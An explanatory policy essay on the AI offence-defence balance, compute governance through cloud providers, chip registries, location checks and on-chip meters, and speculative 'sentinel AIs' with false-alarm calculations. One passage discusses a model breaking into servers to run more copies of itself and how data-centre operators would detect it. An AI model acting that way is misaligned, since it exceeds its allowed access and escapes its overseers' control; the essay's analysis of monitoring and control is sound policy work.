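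HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* says Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using AI to exploit an unknown flaw. VulnCheck, however, links 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and has identified only two that attackers exploited. That is somewhat reassuring about the listed flaws, but it is little evidence about unpublished ones.

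Defenders will keep getting better models. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic released another improved version of Mythos in November. But better models may not help much while repairs are slow. Suppose a set of programs has 1,000 serious flaws. The defender's model finds 800 of them, and the attacker's weaker model later finds 500 of those 800. If maintainers repair 90% of what the defender finds, about 50 of the attacker's 500 flaws still work. If they repair only 12%, about 440 still work. Upgrading the defender's model to find all 1,000 flaws would still leave the attacker with about 440 unless maintainers also repaired a larger share.

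More compute could help with the repairs themselves. Models can already propose repairs, test them and remove duplicate reports. But a faulty repair can break the software that hospitals or banks run on, so maintainers still have to decide which repairs to trust.

### Systems that nobody repairs

An attacker can try the same method on thousands of organisations and needs only a few successes, while each defender has to protect its own mix of software. The forum post *The dual use gap* says that better defensive AI may never reach abandoned programs, small teams and ordinary people's phones. An abandoned program may have nobody left to patch it, in which case its margin is negative however long the lag is.

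Even good coverage leaves gaps. Suppose an organisation has 500 systems that an attacker could reach, and each has a 1% chance of missing an important repair. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is open is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

One vulnerable system need not lead to disaster if the organisation has other defences. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed activity logs, none of which depends on a particular patch arriving in time. Separating networks and keeping backups also limit what an intruder can do. Schools, small companies and local governments often lack the staff to do this work, and access to a stronger model would not fix that shortage.

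### Biological weapons

The offence-defence balance is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Biology may favour attackers more than software does. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable model for predicting protein shapes may still fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Even when a model suggests a treatment, people have to test, manufacture and deliver it to patients.

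These defences take far longer than a software update. Suppose a country needs three years to stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. If the dangerous capability spreads two years after it first appears, the country has to start at least a year before any model has it. Toner argues that this moment has already come for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because developers' own tests gave clear warning.

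Because a biological weapon also takes materials and equipment, defenders have more opportunities to stop an attack before it happens. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request, and governments can track dangerous materials. These checks work whether or not the attacker used AI, and regardless of how much compute they had.

Governable compute can support this work without being central to it. Frontier models could help assess the danger of new compounds or spot outbreaks earlier. Trusted experts could also test whether a model would help them get past existing safeguards, so governments can close any gaps they find.

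### Resilience or restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for this kind of preparation over restricting what AI companies can release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a restriction soon loses its effect unless governments keep extending it. They fear repeated extensions would lead to licences for new models and state control over what researchers may publish. A defence that depends only on restricted access could also fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

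Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that finds flaws automatically. These tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and anyone could download them, yet they became a standard part of defence. Defenders often had the advantage of full access to the systems they were testing. This is good evidence that a dual-use tool can end up helping defenders, but the older tools did not plan and carry out a whole network attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and that restricting access may help in the short run.

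Toner compares AI with an imaginary world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, a policy that tried to prevent anyone from having a fixed AI capability would have to cover smaller and smaller computers.

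The case for restriction starts from the premise that some attacks would be catastrophic if even one succeeded. Toner credits Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang with the clearest recent statement of this case. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to secure the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards to make those models refuse harmful requests. Toner accepts their premises that such attacks may become much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society is not ready, but rejects the conclusion that indefinite restriction is the only answer.

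Pilz and colleagues also think governments may have to limit the spread of a capability if it strongly favours attackers, if the only effective defence would be too invasive, or if the model itself is uncontrollable. They recommend preparing the legal powers in advance, since nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will need limiting. Resilience is a weak response in these cases because it helps a society recover from a harm such as an epidemic but does not prevent it.

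Restrictions on a model are hard to enforce once people can run it themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that methods borrowed from nuclear inspections are no longer enough for such models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restrictions can push users towards less visible providers. It suggests that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more users visible to auditors, though not those determined to avoid oversight.

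The two sides disagree less about short delays. Toner finds that many supporters of restriction really want a delay of a year or two, partly because they expect fast progress and worry about AI escaping human control. Toner also supports limited delays, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

The earlier table shows that, with a four-month lag, waiting another three months to publish a comparable open-weight model would change the overloaded project's margin from 45 days late to 45 days early. The hospital would still be 199 days late. It would gain more from installing updates every month, which would cut its delay by about 335 days without restricting AI.

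A long halt to frontier training would delay new dangers, but it would also stop leading developers from building stronger defensive models while better methods kept improving what small clusters could do. Defenders could still use large clusters to run more copies of existing models than attackers could. Whether this was enough would depend on how many known weaknesses people had fixed by then.

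## Can governable compute be monitored, and can it help monitor the rest?

A cloud company can already tell how much compute a large customer has used, and probably whether the customer was training a model, without reading the customer's data. Governments could build on this to monitor large clusters, mostly with existing technology, at least within one country. A separate proposal, still speculative, is to run powerful AI models on those clusters to look for attacks and dangerous projects elsewhere, including on hardware that nobody oversees. If the models were used to monitor home computers, nearly all their alarms would probably be false.

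### Four roles for cloud companies

Many AI developers rent their hardware, so a regulator can work through the companies that own it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to banks, which check customers' identities, keep records and act against illegal payments. It describes four roles a cloud company could play.

| Role | What the company does | Feasibility in 2024 |
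|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Records who used how much compute | Highly feasible, and already routine for billing |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of job is running and how much compute it takes | Likely feasible for large jobs, but not for details such as the training data |
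| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A cloud company could ask for proof of notification before it provides the chips. If the customer says it is training several small models, the company can check whether the pattern of use fits that claim. If it doesn't, the company can ask for an explanation, as a bank would about an odd payment, and then report the case or suspend the job.

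The securer's role affects diffuse compute most directly, because a stolen model can run on hardware that no cloud company controls. It is also the role in which Heim and colleagues find existing practice weakest against the most capable thieves.

Some developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these developers, so that a company could not avoid oversight by calling its use internal. But a company that is both provider and customer would be checking itself, so a regulator would also need outside evidence.

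### What a provider can see without reading the data

A cloud company knows which chips a customer rented, for how long, how they were connected, and how much power and network capacity they used. From this it can roughly estimate how much compute the customer used. A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, for example, could perform at most about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16-bit numbers, just above the EU's threshold. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, the total is 4.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold, so the company also has to measure how busy the chips were.

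*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. At 40% of peak speed, the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to about 70 million H100-hours, so a warning set at a tenth of the threshold would come at 7 million. Small customers would stay far below that, since sixteen H100s running for 90 days use only about 35,000 hours.

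The same measurements can help show what kind of job is running. Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for long periods. Researchers have used records from an MIT computing system to train software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use, network traffic and processor activity. It was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who don't cooperate.

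Even software that is 95% accurate can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the software correctly classifies 95% of both training and other jobs. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. A cloud company can handle these false alarms because it knows its customers and can ask them about the flagged jobs.

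A cloud company cannot learn which data a model was trained on, or whether a developer ran a safety test, without access to the customer's code or data. Many customers would refuse that access, especially when the cloud company is also a competitor. "Confidential computing" may eventually solve this problem by running the job in a sealed part of the chip that even the chip's owner cannot look into. The chip then produces a signed record of what ran there, so a developer could prove that it had run a safety test without revealing the model. In April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the versions available on GPUs did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips, so they could not be used to verify a whole frontier training run.

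### Registries, location checks and meters

Cloud records do not cover chips on users' own premises, so researchers have proposed building oversight into the supply chain or the chips themselves. The same 2026 paper sorts 20 mechanisms by level of readiness, and the table gives examples from each level.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspections, cutting off cloud customers |
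| Needs engineering work | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, chips that stop without a licence |
| Speculative | Requiring several parties' cryptographic approval to start a training run, built-in limits on links between chips |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally among the least ready. A national regulator can order a company to open its records, but a rival government needs evidence that does not depend on the other side's honesty. Physical inspections can provide some of this evidence without new technology, but they take a lot of staff and cannot run continuously.

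A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity and record its movements from the factory until its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A registry is practical because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. A location check can then test whether a chip is where the registry lists it.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a cryptographic question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply sets a limit on the distance:

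maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slower reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because networks add delays. Researchers estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, about the price of 32 H100s.

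The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not always, because parts of Malaysia are less than 20 miles from Singapore. It isn't enough to identify the building, so inspectors would still need the owner's records.

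On-chip meters would count the operations a chip performs. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, which together would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each circuit has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops working properly unless someone renews the allowance with a signed licence. Another design puts a single guarded processor beside the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but manufacturers designed these to find faults rather than enforce rules.

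Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and metered chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. On the earlier estimates, 16 H100s would become able to train a model like Grok 4 sometime between late 2027 and late 2033, so meters would probably arrive too late to control that capability. They could still help oversee the larger models of the time.

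If a chip needs a licence, whoever issues the licence has power over the chip's owner. If the United States alone could renew licences, it could shut down data centres in any country that had bought the chips. Countries that import chips are unlikely to accept this. One proposed safeguard is to require approval from all or most of a group of governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

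### What was in place by December 2026

Location checks are already in commercial use. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

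The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, probably less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery, but it has not announced any penalties or a start date, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

American rules now also cover rented compute. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to check who uses the chips remotely. In November the Commerce Department issued a broader rule, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as closing a loophole for Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in other countries. An overseas data centre needs a US licence if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia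 Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). If these are the points used in the export controls, the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule can apply to chips already on site. An operator therefore has to know where its customers are based and how much compute they use in total, which makes it both a record keeper and a verifier.

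Faisal also relays a report that Nvidia asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating chips. This may help find diverted chips, but it also lets a private company that decides who gets scarce hardware learn a lot about its customers' businesses.

Congress was also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which still had to pass.

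The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use its own tool supports Foster's account.

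However, the Act might not require any tracking signal. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, which would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits of the chips instead. The department would have a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear sites.

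These measures deal with where chips are and who uses them. They do not track how much compute a developer uses to train a model, so they would not show whether a training run had crossed a threshold.

### Keeping compute where governments can see it

Monitoring is easier if chips stay in large data centres, which is one reason Heim prefers renting chips out to selling them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that security features on the chips are more likely to keep working if the customer never handles the hardware. But he warned that policymakers put too much faith in these features, which take years to make secure. They might not be necessary in a well-run data centre, because the operator already controls the hardware.

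The November rule exists because Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not import. The government can enforce it by telling data centres to stop these rentals, but it could not do the same with chips already sold. Heim and colleagues say that oversight through cloud companies also depends on other countries adopting similar rules, and that some will worry about American control.

Registries and meters also depend on a concentrated supply chain, because a government can only require them of manufacturers it can reach. Controls on chipmaking machines help preserve this concentration, but they also encourage other countries to build their own industries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones fail to stop diversion. If China developed its own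 full supply chain, its chips would have meters only if China agreed to add them.

Heim's most ambitious suggestion was a "compute bank", similar to the bank that countries have created for nuclear fuel. A new international agency could run a set of data centres and decide who may use them to develop frontier systems. The agency would know where its chips were and could stop a project immediately. It could also give access to researchers in countries with few data centres.

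But a compute bank would put a lot of power in one institution. Whoever controlled it could favour established companies, refuse academics or shut out political rivals. Developers would have to trust the institution with their most valuable secrets. A compute bank would also do nothing about gaming cards that people already own.

### Wiblin's sentinel AIs

Oversight of large clusters cannot stop someone from misusing a model on a home computer. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, suggested that governments and large companies could use their better models to guard against this. He imagined "sentinel AIs" that constantly monitor the internet and step in when a person or a state begins to do something very harmful with AI. He was uneasy that these models might fight one another far too fast for people to follow, let alone join in. According to the episode's introduction, both men found the idea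 more terrifying than reassuring, even though it might be the best option available.

Heim replied that they were speculating. He said such a system might work well, but that defence might turn out to be "more manual" than Wiblin imagined. He expected defenders to have better models than attackers, so he thought defensive systems might be enough, particularly alongside good monitoring of data centres. Sentinels would therefore depend on the ordinary oversight of clusters, which makes it harder for an attacker to secretly gather as much compute as the defender.

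They also discussed a model that breaks into servers to run more copies of itself. Heim expected data centre operators to detect it because their capacity is limited and they try to keep most of it in use. Extra copies would take computing power from paying customers, who would notice that their jobs had slowed down or failed. People discovered hidden cryptocurrency-mining software in much the same way, when their computers became slow. Heim also wanted data centres to have a "big red off switch" for emergencies, although operators compete on how rarely their service stops.

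In these cases the owner of the computer is a victim and has a reason to complain, but when the owner is the one misusing the model, nobody on the owner's side will report it.

### What a sentinel could see

A sentinel that protects a company's network can look for unusual logins, attempts to exploit known flaws and waves of similar phishing emails. These signs appear at the target whether the attacker used a data centre or a gaming card. The network's owner can authorise the monitoring, and many companies already use this kind of software. Cloud companies could look for similar signs in how customers use their services. Such a sentinel can detect little of a biological weapons project until someone orders materials or equipment.

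A model running on a home computer gives an outside observer much less evidence. An RTX 4090 draws up to about 450 watts, so running one at full power all day uses 10.8 kilowatt-hours, about a third of what an average American home uses in a day. An electricity company could notice the increase but couldn't tell an AI model from a video game or a heater. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as 330 such cards.

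Network traffic doesn't reveal much either. Once downloaded, an open-weight model can run without an internet connection, and most people download these models for ordinary reasons. To learn what the model is doing, a sentinel would have to run on the computer itself, where it could also see the owner's messages, photographs and work.

### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a sentinel watches N machines, of which n are part of a dangerous project. It detects a share d of those projects and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless machines. The proportion of its alarms that are real is:

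(d × n) ÷ (d × n + f × (N − n))

The table compares 1,000 large clusters, five of which run a forbidden project, and 100 million home computers, 100 of which are in dangerous use. In every row, the sentinel detects 99% of the dangerous projects. These numbers are all assumptions, since no source gives measured error rates for such a system.

| What the sentinel watches | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
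|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 large clusters | 1% | 5 | 10 | 1 in 3 |
| 100 million home computers | 1% | 99 | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million home computers | 0.1% | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million home computers | 0.001% | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |

Inspectors could visit all 15 flagged clusters. For home computers, at a 0.1% error rate, police would have to search about 100,000 innocent households to find 99 dangerous projects. The last row looks more like ordinary police work, but it requires a sentinel that wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 harmless machines. The software that recognised AI training in a cooperative data centre was correct about 95% of the time. Developers would also have very few real examples of dangerous projects to train a sentinel on.

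These figures assume a single check. Suppose the sentinel checked every computer daily and produced 100,000 false alarms each time. If each alarm took half an hour to review, a reviewer could handle 16 in an eight-hour day, and the government would need 6,250 reviewers to keep up. A fast attack could cause damage while the alarm waited in the queue, so officials would be tempted to let the sentinel act by itself. It might then wrongly disable 100,000 computers in a day, some of which would probably belong to doctors' surgeries or small businesses.

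Limiting what a sentinel may do without approval would reduce this danger. For example, it could block a suspicious connection for ten minutes on its own, but a person would have to approve any search or permanent shutdown. These limits would work better on a company's own network, where staff can quickly reverse a mistake, than in millions of homes. They would not settle who decides what counts as dangerous. A government that could inspect every computer for weapons projects could also look for journalists' sources or political opponents.

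### Whether the safeguards would survive on small hardware

The main safeguard in Heim and colleagues' scheme is that it covers only customers who use enough compute to develop or run frontier systems. Nearly all of these customers are companies, and European privacy law protects information about companies much less strictly than information about individuals, so this limit also avoids many legal problems. Extending the scheme to home computers would remove the exemption for small users and make most of the information personal.

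Heim and colleagues also propose that cloud companies keep most of the records and hand them over only when the law requires it. Governments would otherwise see combined, anonymous statistics, and spot checks would be enough for less risky activities. At home there is no cloud company between the owner and the state, so the government would have to collect the records directly or make chip manufacturers or internet providers do so.

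Technical safeguards might in principle extend to consumer devices, but it would be difficult. Confidential computing could let a home computer prove that it was not running a forbidden model without revealing anything else. But every consumer device would need the feature, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that security designed for data centres may not hold up in small devices, where researchers keep finding flaws. Joint approval by several governments might work for a few hundred large training runs a year, but not for the millions of jobs that people run at home.

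Search warrants would carry over best, because they already apply to homes. They require evidence against a particular person, which may come from an attack on a network, an order for dangerous materials or a tip from someone who knows the suspect. Police can get all of this evidence without a sentinel on anyone's computer.
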